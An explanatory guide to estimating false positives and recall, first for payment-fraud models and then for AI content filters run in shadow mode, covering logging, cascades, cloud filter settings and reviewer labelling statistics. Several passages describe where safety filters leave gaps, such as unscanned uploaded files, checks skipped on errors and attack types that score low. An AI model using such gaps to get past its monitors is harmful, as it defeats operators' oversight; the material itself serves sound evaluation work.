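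The method also assumes that payments are independent, which they often aren't. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of being allowed, a fraudster who tries a stolen card ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat's solution was to make one random decision for each checkout session and apply it to every attempt in that session. The company should also calculate the standard error from sessions, since ten attempts by the same person provide much less information than ten attempts by different people.

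### Varying the chance by score

Letting through a uniform 5% of blocked payments wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. If a model blocks everything with a score above 50, a payment with a score of 51 is about as likely to be legitimate as fraudulent, while one with a score of 100 is nearly always fraud. Manapat therefore recommended letting more through just above the threshold and very few at the top. He compared this to a budget. If the risk team allows $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses, it should spend most of that on the uncertain cases.

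Each exception then needs its own weight. If pᵢ is the chance that payment i had of getting through, the formulas are:

estimated false positives = sum of 1 ÷ pᵢ over the exceptions that proved good

standard error = square root of the sum of (1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ² over the same payments

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. When every pᵢ is 0.05, it gives the same 3,000 and 240 as before. In Manapat's toy example, two payments above the threshold of 50 get through. The fraudulent one had a 20% chance of getting through, so it counts as five payments. The good one had a 25% chance, so it counts as four. The estimated precision is 5 ÷ 9, or 56%.

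To see the effect on cost and accuracy, suppose the 10,000 flagged payments fall into three score bands.

| Score band | Payments | Good | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 540 | 2,460 |
| Top | 3,000 | 60 | 2,940 |

The company could set the chances for the three bands in several ways.

| Chance of getting through (lowest, middle, top band) | Frauds let through | Standard error |
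|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 350 | 239 |
| 10%, 4%, 1% | 288 | 201 |
| 10%, 4%, 0.1% | 261 | 307 |

Replacing the uniform 5% chance with 10%, 4% and 1% lets through less fraud and gives a more accurate estimate. For a given number of frauds let through, the error is smallest when the chance in each band is proportional to the square root of the band's ratio of good to fraudulent payments. Here that gives a ratio of about 10 to 3.8 to 1.2, close to the second row. The company doesn't know the true shares in advance, but it can use last month's estimates.

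Cutting the top band to 0.1% would stop only 27 more frauds and make the estimate much worse. In about 94% of months, none of the 60 good payments in that band would get through, and the estimate would be slightly too low. In most of the other months, exactly one would get through and add 1,000 false positives to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but the company sees only one month at a time. In a month when no good payment from the top band gets through, the standard error formula gives about 186, which is too low because the formula uses only the payments in the sample.

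Stripe had this problem when it tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window. Some payments with a score of 100 had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through and therefore a weight of 10,000. The figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Manapat suggested checking such estimates by bootstrapping, which means drawing a random sample of the same size from the log, with repeats allowed, recalculating the estimate, and repeating both steps perhaps 1,000 times. This shows how much the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted payments, but only if the log contains some.

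### Late and mistaken labels

Random exceptions still need correct labels, and chargebacks take time to arrive. In Manapat's example, the team waited 60 days before treating a payment without a dispute as good. Zamir recommends waiting at least 30 days and preferably 90.

Checking outcomes too early makes a fraud model look worse than it is. Suppose the company checks its 500 exceptions after a month, when only 280 of the 350 fraudulent ones have led to a dispute. The other 70 look like good payments, so the company counts 220 good payments instead of 150 and estimates 4,400 false positives instead of 3,000. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detection method that flagged accounts on an online platform that weren't on the list of known fraudsters at the time. These would normally count as false positives, but a check of 20 of them showed that the platform had since deactivated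 them all, and the case notes pointed to payment fraud.

Waiting longer makes the labels more reliable, but the resulting estimate describes older traffic. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no analysis of past data can avoid this tradeoff without an additional assumption. The proof compares two hypothetical worlds with identical logs up to today, where today's automatic decisions are all correct in one and all wrong in the other. Today's labels haven't arrived yet, so no analysis of the data can distinguish the two worlds.

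Deng therefore has the company state in advance how fast the error rate could change. The company multiplies this rate by the average age of its labels and adds the result to the upper limit of its estimate. In the running example, the upper limit for the share of flagged payments that are good is about 35%. If the labels are 75 days old on average and the company assumes that the share rises by at most 0.04 percentage points a day, it adds an allowance of three points and gets 38%. If the share can rise faster than that, the limit may be too low. Deng also warns against inferring the allowance from the model's scores, since the scores can stay stable while the share of fraud among payments with those scores changes. The paper tests the method on three public datasets with simulated audits, so it doesn't show how the method performs in a working fraud department.

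Some labels stay wrong however long the company waits. Stripe's *Fraud detection software* notes that customers sometimes dispute payments they actually authorised. The company then counts a good payment as fraud and underestimates its false positives. If 35 of the 350 disputes in the example were false, the estimate should be 185 × 20 = 3,700 rather than 3,000. When cardholders never notice a fraudulent payment, the company counts it as good and overestimates its false positives. A larger sample doesn't correct either error, and each wrong label shifts the estimate by the weight of its exception, which is 20 at a uniform 5% exception rate. Leela Senthil Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* lists three major problems in building Stripe's system, one of which was choosing a definition of fraud that works for all merchants.

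### Control groups

A payment that one model flags but lets through may still be stopped by another rule, a manual review or the customer's bank. Zamir describes a more drastic test, in which the company exempts a random sample of all traffic, typically 1%, from every check it controls. This shows what would happen if the company had no fraud system.

The company can also estimate one model's false positives from the control group, as long as the model keeps scoring those payments without blocking any. In the running example, a 1% control group would contain about 100 of the 10,000 payments that the live model flags. If 30 of them proved good, the estimate would again be 3,000, but with a standard error of about 545. Random exceptions at a rate of 1% would be just as accurate, because the model would have allowed the other 9,900 payments in the control group anyway. The control group is worthwhile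 mainly because it also reveals good payments that the company's other checks would have stopped.

It also costs more, because fraud that any of those checks would have caught gets through. Zamir considers control groups practical only for companies with enough traffic to get useful numbers from 1% of it and enough money to absorb the losses.

Control groups can also give biased results. If a company exempts the same accounts for months, fraudsters may notice which ones always work and use them more. The group would then contain more fraud than ordinary traffic, and the system's precision would look higher than it is. Banks may still decline some of the exempt payments, and if those are mostly fraudulent, the fraud rate among payments with known outcomes will be too low.

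### Linking blocked customers to later behaviour

A company can also identify wrongly blocked payments without letting any fraud through. Many customers try again after a block, perhaps with another card or email address. If the company can link the two attempts through the account or device and the second payment turns out to be good, the first was probably good too. Zamir calls this the most underrated method and recommends it as the main continuous source of labels once the company has built software to match identities.

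The false positives that linking finds are very likely real, but it misses an unknown number of others. According to Stripe, customers whose payment fails at checkout often don't try again. Customers with a long history are also easier to match than first-time buyers. If linking identifies 900 good customers among the 10,000 blocked payments, there were probably at least 900 false positives. The company can't scale this number up, as it can with random exceptions, because it doesn't know what share of wrongly blocked customers return and can be recognised.

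Lenders do something similar when they check credit records to see how rejected applicants repaid other loans. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (Barakova, Glennon and Palvia) studied this practice with a nationally representative sample of credit records and found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affects forecast accuracy. But someone who repaid a small loan elsewhere might have defaulted on the larger one they wanted, and applicants whom every lender rejected leave no record to check.

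In automated trading, a company can directly observe what the market does after it rejects a trade. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a system for cryptocurrency exchanges that keeps recording the market after rejecting a trade. But the recorded prices may differ from those that would have followed the trade, since buying or selling can itself move the price.

Companies can also ask customers whether a blocked payment was theirs. Zamir limits this to accounts the company already trusts, since a stranger's answer is unreliable. He also warns that a "yes" must not lift the block automatically, or fraudsters will approve their own payments. Like linking, this method leaves out some customers, in this case those who don't reply.

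Manual review avoids that gap, because the company can draw a random sample of blocked payments and have experienced investigators label them. It is slow and expensive, and some cases remain unclear. Suppose investigators review 500 blocked payments and judge 140 good, 310 fraudulent and 50 unclear. If all the firm judgements are correct, the share of good payments could still be anywhere from 28% to 38%. Zamir thinks this is often good enough, since a company looking for its worst rules doesn't need to know whether a rule is right 45% or 48% of the time.

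## Setting up a shadow run for an AI content filter

When a filter in a shadow run flags a harmless chemistry question, the user doesn't see the flag and so can't dispute it. Fraud teams can wait for chargebacks to show which transactions were fraudulent, but reviewers of a shadow run have to judge each flag from the log alone. The operator therefore has to decide before the run what to log and which result would justify enforcement.

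### Decisions before the run

Setup starts with a written policy, because reviewers will judge every flag against it. The policy should state what the operator forbids and, separately, which harmless requests it means to block as a safety margin. In the running example, counting 3,000 such harmless requests as correct flags raised precision from 15% to 75%. A team that decides how to count them after reading the flags can choose whichever answer makes the filter look better.

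The operator then keeps the filter's version and threshold the same for the whole run, since the same score can mean different things in different versions. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a moderation model for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, one of which had an extra stage of training on the platform's policies. The version with extra training had higher average confidence (0.814 against 0.788), but both were right about 84% of the time. A threshold chosen for one version could therefore select a different share of accounts with the other, and the platform sets thresholds separately for each model.

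The guarded model should stay the same too, because the filter scores its answers. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe trained on one model's activations can't simply be reused on another model. If the filter, the threshold or the guarded model changes during the run, the operator should restart the window.

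The traffic in the run should match the traffic the filter will later guard, but gaps are easy to miss. For example, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the Model Armor filter doesn't scan PDFs or other uploaded documents when it runs as part of that platform, so a shadow run there would leave them out. If scoring all traffic costs too much, the operator can score a random sample of accounts. Sampling individual exchanges would break up conversations.

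The unit counted should match what enforcement would act on. For a filter that stops single answers, the unit is the exchange. Xiaohongshu's model classifies whole accounts because the platform restricts or freezes accounts. If a filter flags three exchanges in a conversation of twelve, the log contains three flagged exchanges but one flagged conversation, and the operator should decide beforehand which number to report.

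The shadow run has to last long enough to produce a useful number of flags. Suppose a smaller company handles 20,000 exchanges a day and the filter flags 0.05% of them, or ten a day. If reviewers find that 15% of the first week's 70 flags are correct, the true precision could plausibly be between 7% and 23%. Four weeks would produce 280 flags and narrow the range to about 11% to 19%.

It is best to run the filter for whole weeks, because people ask different things on weekdays and weekends. Holidays can also affect traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, when laboratories and universities may have sent fewer requests than usual.

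Finally, before anyone reads the log, the operator writes down what result would permit enforcement. The criteria might require that the upper limit of the estimated false positive rate be below 0.05% and that every recurring kind of false positive be fixed. They should also cover an inconclusive result, because a team that wants to launch its filter will be tempted to treat having too few flags to judge as a pass.

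### What to log

The log needs a row for every exchange, including those the filter doesn't flag, because the false positive rate is a share of all benign exchanges.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, exchange ID and conversation ID | Counting by exchange, conversation or day |
| Score at each stage | Calculating the flag rate at other thresholds |
| First position over the threshold | Finding where a streaming filter would have cut the answer |
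| Final decision and mode (shadow or enforcing) | Counting flags and keeping the two modes apart |
| Versions of the policy, filter, threshold and guarded model | Separating rows from before and after a change |
| Decisions of other filters | Finding flags that enforcement wouldn't add |
| Whether the model refused by itself | Finding users who would have got no answer anyway |
| Pseudonymous account key | Counting affected users |
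| Errors, and how much of the text the filter read | Separating unflagged exchanges from unscored ones |
| Test marker | Removing the company's own test prompts |

A flag matters less to the user if the model has already refused to answer. If the model refused 1,000 of the 4,250 benign requests flagged in the running example, those 1,000 would still count as false positives under the policy, but enforcement would block only 3,250 answers. Refusals don't always follow a fixed wording, so finding them takes a reviewer or another classifier. Cunningham and colleagues used language models to remove refusals from their test data.

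A pseudonymous account key is a code that stays the same for each account but doesn't reveal whose it is. The operator can use it to count how many accounts the false positives affect. If a developer's program sends the same harmless prompt 2,000 times, the log may contain 2,000 false positives from one account. The operator can generate the codes with a secret key stored separately from the log.

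The log should have a separate field for errors because some systems let traffic through when the filter fails. If Model Armor is unreachable or hits an internal error, Google's platform skips the check and continues with the request, so the log has no score for that exchange. Suppose this happens to one million of the ten million exchanges, and the filter flags 4,500 of the rest. Dividing by all ten million gives a flag rate of 0.045%, but the filter flagged 0.05% of the exchanges it checked.

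The log should also record text that the filter couldn't read in full. If a filter reads only the first part of a long document, its low score doesn't cover the rest.

### Input filters, streaming filters and cascades

An input filter needs only the prompt, so the operator can even run it on stored prompts from the previous month and compare several versions without affecting live traffic. Each stored prompt must include everything the filter would have received at the time, such as files, search results and earlier messages.

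A streaming output filter stops an answer at the first flag, so scoring only the finished answer can miss flags raised partway through. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model writes 600 tokens about poisonous plants. The score rises to 0.7 at token 180, where the answer describes a toxin, and falls to 0.1 by the end, after the first-aid advice. The finished answer scores below the threshold, but an enforced filter would have cut off the last 420 tokens.

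The log has to include the first position in each answer where the score exceeds the threshold. It should also include each answer's highest score, so that the operator can calculate the flag rate at any threshold. To find where other thresholds would cut off the answers, the operator has to log the first crossing of each threshold or keep every score.

The shadow run must log the scores the filter acts on. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. They average over 16 tokens during training and switch to a moving average in live use. The scores are logits, where zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25. With a threshold of zero, a log of the raw token scores would show a crossing that wouldn't trigger the smoothed filter.

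The filter may also cut the answer slightly after the score crosses the threshold. The exchange filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe, for example, checks the answer in batches of tokens. If a filter checks 20 tokens at a time and the score crosses the threshold at token 185, the filter can't stop the answer before token 200. The log should record the positions of both the crossing and the cut.

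In a cascade, only the final decision counts as a flag. In the final system by Cunningham and colleagues, that decision depends on 0.55 times the first stage's score plus 0.45 times the second stage's. For example, if the first stage escalates any exchange that scores above 1 and the system refuses when the combined score is above 0, only escalated exchanges with a combined score above 0 count as flags.

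| Exchange | First score | Second score | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 0.75 | Flag |
| B | 2 | −4 | −0.7 | No flag |
| C | −3 | Not scored | None | No flag |

The second stage scores exchange A as harmless, but the first stage's score is high enough to flag it anyway. An operator who logs only the second score would count A as unflagged, and one who logs only escalations would count B as flagged.

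Exchange C shows a limit of cascade logs. A second score of 5 would have given it a combined score of 0.6, enough for a flag, but it was never escalated to the second stage. The operator can use the log to estimate the effect of escalating less traffic, but not of escalating more. Sending a random 1% of the unescalated exchanges to the second stage would make that estimate possible. With ten million exchanges and an escalation rate of 5.5%, this would add about 94,500 exchanges to the second stage's 550,000, or 17% more work.

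Some cascades have more than two outcomes. At Xiaohongshu, an older model flags suspicious accounts and a newer one reviews them. The newer model automatically escalates about 10% of them, releases those it classifies as harmless with high confidence, and leaves the rest under their original restrictions. The releases freed about 20% of the good accounts that the older model had wrongly flagged. A log that recorded only the older model's hits would count all of these freed accounts as restricted.

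### Non-blocking settings in commercial products

Companies that build on someone else's model often use their cloud provider's filters. AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud each offer a setting that reports what a filter detects without blocking it.

| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Detect mode | Annotate only | Inspect only |
| Where results appear | Trace returned with the response | Annotations in the response | Cloud Logging |
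| Who can use it | Any customer | Approved customers only, for the main harm categories | Any customer |
| Main risk | Only coarse confidence levels | Turns off blocking for that category | Can disable the platform's own filters |

AWS added detect mode to Amazon Bedrock Guardrails in April 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications*, 2025). AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the operator can set the action separately for prompts and responses. When the action is set to NONE, the trace still records the kind of content detected, the filter's confidence and its strength setting.

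AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists four confidence levels: none, low, medium and high. Raising the filter's strength lowers the confidence it needs to block content, so at high strength it blocks even low-confidence detections. If the filter detects too much, AWS suggests lowering the strength and repeating the evaluation. But a single run at high strength should be enough if the operator records each detection's confidence level. For example, if 900 of 1,000 detections have low confidence, requiring at least medium confidence would remove those 900. The operator can't set a threshold within a level, though, as it could with a continuous score.

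Customers need approval to use annotate only, Microsoft's version of a shadow run, for violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older Foundry portal. Only "managed customers" can apply, and the page states that new customers can't currently get that status. Any customer can use the setting for Prompt Shields, which detect jailbreak attempts, and for filters that look for copyrighted text or code.

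Customers without approval can still test a stricter threshold, because the filter annotates content at every severity level, including levels it doesn't block. A company that blocks medium and high severity can count the low-severity annotations to work out how many more prompts or answers the strictest setting would block. The company can't use this method to observe what would have happened after the content it already blocks.

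In Microsoft's newer portal, a guardrail is a set of controls, each of which specifies a risk, the points where the system checks for it, and the response. Assigning a guardrail changes the model's behaviour immediately, so Microsoft recommends testing on a model or agent that isn't in production. This is a sensible way to check the settings, but it can't show how often the filter would flag real users' traffic.

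Whether Model Armor blocks content by default depends on how the operator turns it on. Floor settings, which apply to a whole project, start in inspect-only mode when the operator connects them to Google's Agent Platform from the command line. Templates apply to individual requests, and the reference for a beta version of Google Cloud's software library lists blocking as the default when a template doesn't specify a mode. An operator who assumes that templates also start in inspect-only mode could accidentally block users.

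An inspect-only template could also remove protection that users had before the run, because the platform ignores its own safety filters when a request uses a template. Floor settings can run alongside the platform's filters, in which case the more restrictive result applies. They are therefore safer for a shadow run, although the platform's filters will still hide some outcomes. By default, floor settings use a filter version labelled "Stable", and the operator should record which version that is during the run.

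### Exposure and privacy

If the running example covers 28 days, the 750 harmful exchanges that shadow mode lets through come to about 27 a day. A run four times as long would roughly halve the margin of error but would let through four times as many harmful exchanges.

Leaving an older filter on reduces the harm, but it hides the outcomes of whatever that filter blocks, as a live fraud model does. The operator can also enforce only the highest scores and shadow the rest. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 flags score above a second, much higher threshold, and 270 of those are harmful. Blocking them would reduce the number of harmful exchanges that get through from 750 to 480. The operator would lose the full answers for those 300 flags but keep them for the other 4,700, where most of the false positives are. Running an input filter on stored prompts adds no exposure, because those exchanges have already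 taken place.

The log creates a privacy risk. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* says that turning on Cloud Logging records all user prompts and model responses along with the filter's results, and its *Configure logging* says the log contains additional metadata. An operator that needs the text of 5,000 flagged exchanges could therefore end up storing all ten million.

An operator that runs its own filter can store less by keeping scores and versions for every exchange but text only for flagged exchanges and a random sample of the others. It needs the sample to estimate how much harmful traffic the filter misses. However, the operator can't later run a new filter version on text it didn't keep.

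A log with pseudonymous keys can still identify people, because prompts often contain names or other personal details and the operator may be able to join the log to other records. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* explains how to do this and mentions finding the end user's identity as one reason. Few people should have access to both sets of records.

Retention limits affect how many flags reviewers can label. At three minutes each, reading 5,000 flagged exchanges takes 250 hours, or about eight weeks for one person who reviews for six hours a day. If the operator has promised to delete conversations after two weeks, it needs more reviewers or a random sample of flags. It should choose before the run, because otherwise the labeled flags will be the ones reviewers happened to reach before deletion.

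### A run with its rules fixed in advance

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a shadow run that followed rules written beforehand. Scientists call this pre-registration and use it to avoid choosing an analysis that gives the result they want. Wu's detector checks the output of an AI agent system once a day for errors that the system has turned into plausible text, such as an error page that became an analysis of a "platform crisis". It isn't a content filter, and when it is on, its flags lower quality scores and alert a person but don't block anything.

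Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for turning the detector on. Every recurring false positive had to be fixed. The detector had to have either caught a real error or raised no flags during the window. And days without flags had to use almost no calls to a language model.

In offline tests, the detector caught all six known errors and flagged none of four sound outputs. On the first live run, a rule that looks for repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat, a false positive that would have recurred every day. The four sound test outputs had been too few to reveal this problem. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the registered window then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, without a flag.

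Wu turned the detector on because a window without flags satisfied the second condition. That condition is weak, since a detector that never fires would satisfy it too. In the offline tests, Wu's detector had missed all four errors of kinds its rules didn't cover. The 26-day window also included only one run per day, and zero flags in a sample doesn't prove the false positive rate is zero.

The detector again raised no flags in the 12 days that Wu recorded after turning it on. Precision was therefore zero divided by zero, which Wu reported as undefined, as the rules required. Wu acknowledged that the live data couldn't show whether there was nothing to catch or the detector was unable to catch what was there. The people who built the detector also judged it, and the project had no outside reviewers.

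A check of the setup before the switch found two faults. The program that started the detector never loaded the file with the mode setting, so the detector would have stayed in shadow mode even with the setting "on". Automated tests had also been adding invented failures to the live score history about three times a day for roughly two months. An audit on the first day after the switch found that the system was adding flags too late to change the scores, although the reports listed flags as now affecting them.

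An AI company can check for faults like these by sending marked test prompts that the filter should flag, before and during the run. If those prompts don't produce flags in the log, a lack of other flags is no evidence that the filter has few false positives.

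## Labelling the flags and calculating the false positive rate

There are no chargebacks to show which flags were wrong, so someone has to judge the flags against the operator's written policy. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) define the right answer as the one human annotators or a language model reach when applying the deployer's policy. They caution that closer agreement with these judgements isn't the same as closer agreement with the policy itself.

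Every false positive is a flag, so the operator can count false positives by reviewing only the flags. In the running example, the log contains 5,000 flags. Reviewers read a random sample of 400, which takes 20 person-hours at three minutes per flag.

### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need to see the whole exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven models. Of these prompts, 53% were labelled malicious, but only 509 (8.5%) got an unsafe answer from any model. The prompt labels matched one annotator's judgement of the whole exchange only 61% of the time. A reviewer who saw only prompts would confirm many flags on exchanges where the model answered safely.

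That is a mistake only if the policy concerns what the model returns. If the policy forbids the request itself, reviewers can judge from the prompt alone, so they need to be told which applies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some consistently marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Clearer instructions would fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the rating policy didn't clearly allow or forbid, so the policy needed rewriting. People can also disagree because they have different values, and then the operator has to decide whose view the policy follows.

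Reviewers should not see the filter's score or decision, because it can sway their labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Working alone, a majority of annotators chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When annotators could see the proposals, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Measured against the human labels, GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though its answers hadn't changed. Seeing the proposals didn't make the annotators faster. Specialists applying a precise policy may be harder to sway than these crowdworkers, whose task was subjective.

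In a shadow run, this effect would make the filter look better than it is. If seeing the score led reviewers to call a tenth of the benign flags harmful, the estimate in the running example would drop from 4,250 false positives to 3,825.

Hiding the score from reviewers doesn't help much if they know that everything in their queue was flagged. The operator can mix in unflagged exchanges, which it needs anyway to estimate recall.

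### Disagreement and unclear cases

If only one person labels each flag, the operator can't tell how reliable the labels are. Two reviewers should therefore label each flag, or at least a good part of the sample, without seeing each other's answers. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

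If both reviewers call 85% of flags benign, they would agree on 74.5% by chance alone (0.85² + 0.15²). Actual agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of 0.69, which is decent but much less impressive than the raw 92%.

Published agreement figures for safety labels are similar or lower. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people agreed on 93% of exchanges, for a kappa of 0.66, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on a selection of prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. Flags from a shadow run are probably closer to this second case, since many of them are borderline under the policy.

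A third reviewer can settle the disagreements, also without seeing the earlier labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had reviewers relabel the 84 responses on which an automated grader and the first human label disagreed, using only the request and response. The reviewers overturned 18 of the first human labels. They didn't recheck the responses on which the grader and the first human had agreed, so any mistakes the two shared remain. An operator that uses a grader this way should also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

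Some flags remain unclear, and a form with only two labels forces reviewers to guess. *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a 2026 study of jailbreaks, let two raters mark responses as ambiguous, and only 132 of its 240 items had a clear label after the raters resolved their disagreements. The study deliberately included many items on which automated graders disagreed, so the share of unclear items in ordinary traffic should be smaller. A third category can also be hard to apply consistently. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, annotators agreed much less about the "sensitive" label than about "safe" and "harmful".

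Suppose the first round in the running example gives 325 benign flags, 50 harmful and 25 unclear. The benign share is then between 81% (if all 25 are harmful) and 87.5% (if all are benign). Wu excluded inconclusive verdicts from the precision calculation for the agent monitor. Doing the same here would give 325 out of 375, or 86.7%, but this assumes that the unclear flags split like the clear ones. It is better to publish the range and then have a senior reviewer decide as many of the 25 as possible. If 15 are benign and 10 harmful, the final count is 340 benign and 60 harmful.

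### From 400 labels to a rate

Of the 400 labelled flags, 85% were on benign exchanges. Applying that share to all 5,000 flags gives an estimated 4,250 false positives. Dividing by the 9,999,000 benign exchanges gives a false positive rate of 0.0425%.

Another random 400 would have given a slightly different share. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty, and it works better than the simplest formula when the share is close to 0% or 100%. With p as the observed share, n as the number of reviews and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

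interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For p = 0.85 and n = 400, it runs from 81.2% to 88.2%.

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign share of flags | 81.2% | 85% | 88.2% |
| False positives | 4,060 | 4,250 | 4,410 |
| False positive rate | 0.0406% | 0.0425% | 0.0441% |

Reviewing 1,600 flags instead of 400 would roughly halve the width of the interval, but it would not reduce the error from labelling mistakes, which the formula does not account for.

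Calculating the false positive rate requires the number of benign exchanges, which nobody has counted. The operator knows there were ten million exchanges but not how many harmful ones the filter missed. When harm is rare, this gap has little effect on the false positive rate but a very large effect on recall.

| Harmful exchanges missed | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0425% | 75% |
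| 10,000 | 0.0425% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0429% | 0.7% |

Even if the filter had missed 100,000 harmful exchanges, or 1% of all traffic, the false positive rate would be only 1% higher in relative terms. An operator that wants only the false positive rate can therefore skip labelling the unflagged traffic, but then it won't know how much of the harm the filter catches.

### Looking for what the filter missed

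In the running example, 250 of the 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful, or about one in 40,000. Reviewers who read a random sample of 5,000 unflagged exchanges would most likely find no harmful ones.

Stratified sampling puts the effort where harmful exchanges are more likely. The operator divides the unflagged traffic into bands by the filter's score, reviews a random sample from each, and multiplies what the reviewers find by the number of exchanges that each review represents. This is the inverse-probability weighting that Stripe applied to its random exceptions. Suppose the band just below the threshold contains 150 harmful exchanges, the middle band 75 and the lowest band 25. A typical result would be:

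| Score band | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful found | Estimated harmful | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 15 | 150 | about 250 |
| Middle | 525,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | about 790 |
| Lowest | 9,450,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | about 28,000 |

The estimate of 150 missed exchanges gives a recall of 750 ÷ 900, or 83%, while the true figure is 75%. The last column is more worrying. A sample of a thousand harmless exchanges from the lowest band can't rule out 28,000 harmful ones among the other nine million, which would put recall below 3%. Stratifying by score measures near misses well, but attacks of a kind the filter doesn't recognise at all get low scores. Grouping the traffic by another signal, such as a second classifier built differently, might find more of these.

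*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, a 2026 study of security rules in instruction files for coding agents, provides a small example of weighting labels by stratum. A classifier judged whether each rule had a matching built-in control, and people labelled 60 items from each of three classifier strata. Each label counted for about 63 items in the largest stratum and 2.4 in the smallest. After weighting, the classifier had 100% recall and 35% precision. A single missed case in the largest stratum would have counted as about 63 misses, so a different sample could easily have given a lower recall.

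The chance of selection can also rise smoothly with the score instead of in fixed bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives items with very low scores some chance too. For three policies, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

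Favouring high-scoring items too strongly can widen the interval. In Pinterest's simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than using it unchanged, because the sample then contained very few low-scoring items, each with a huge weight. Pinterest checks for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the fourth power, it was about 1% of the number of items drawn.

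### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The 85% is the share of flags that reviewers called benign, and reviewers make mistakes in both directions. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978 deals with this. Write θ for the true benign share, b for the share of benign flags that reviewers recognise and h for the share of harmful flags they recognise. Reviewers call a flag benign either correctly or because they have misjudged a harmful one, so, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

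observed share = b × θ + (1 − h) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (observed share + h − 1) ÷ (b + h − 1)

If reviewers recognise 95% of benign flags and 90% of harmful ones, the corrected share of benign flags is (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.75 ÷ 0.85, or about 88%. The share rises because reviewers mislabelled more benign flags than harmful ones, as there were more benign flags to begin with. The corrected estimate is about 4,410 false positives, and precision drops from 15% to 12%.

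The operator has to measure b and h by having experts label some of the flags that the reviewers have labelled, and these measurements are also uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty. If the 95% and 90% come from 100 benign and 100 harmful flags, the paper's formula gives a range from about 82% to 95%, almost twice as wide as the uncorrected one.

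Most of the added width comes from b because most flags are benign, so the experts should spend more of their time on benign flags. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of perhaps ten of each kind and using the results to split the rest. With 200 expert labels in the running example, the best split would be about 170 benign and 30 harmful.

The correction can also be unreliable if b and h are both close to 50%. The denominator is then close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small measurement errors can cause large errors in the result. Too few expert labels can make the correction just as unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 audit of recommendation systems, one error rate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected results for that dataset were below zero. For the content filter,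 the result could instead exceed 100%. If reviewers called 97% of flags benign, the formula would put the true benign share at 102%, which would suggest that b or h is wrong for these flags or that the sample is too small.

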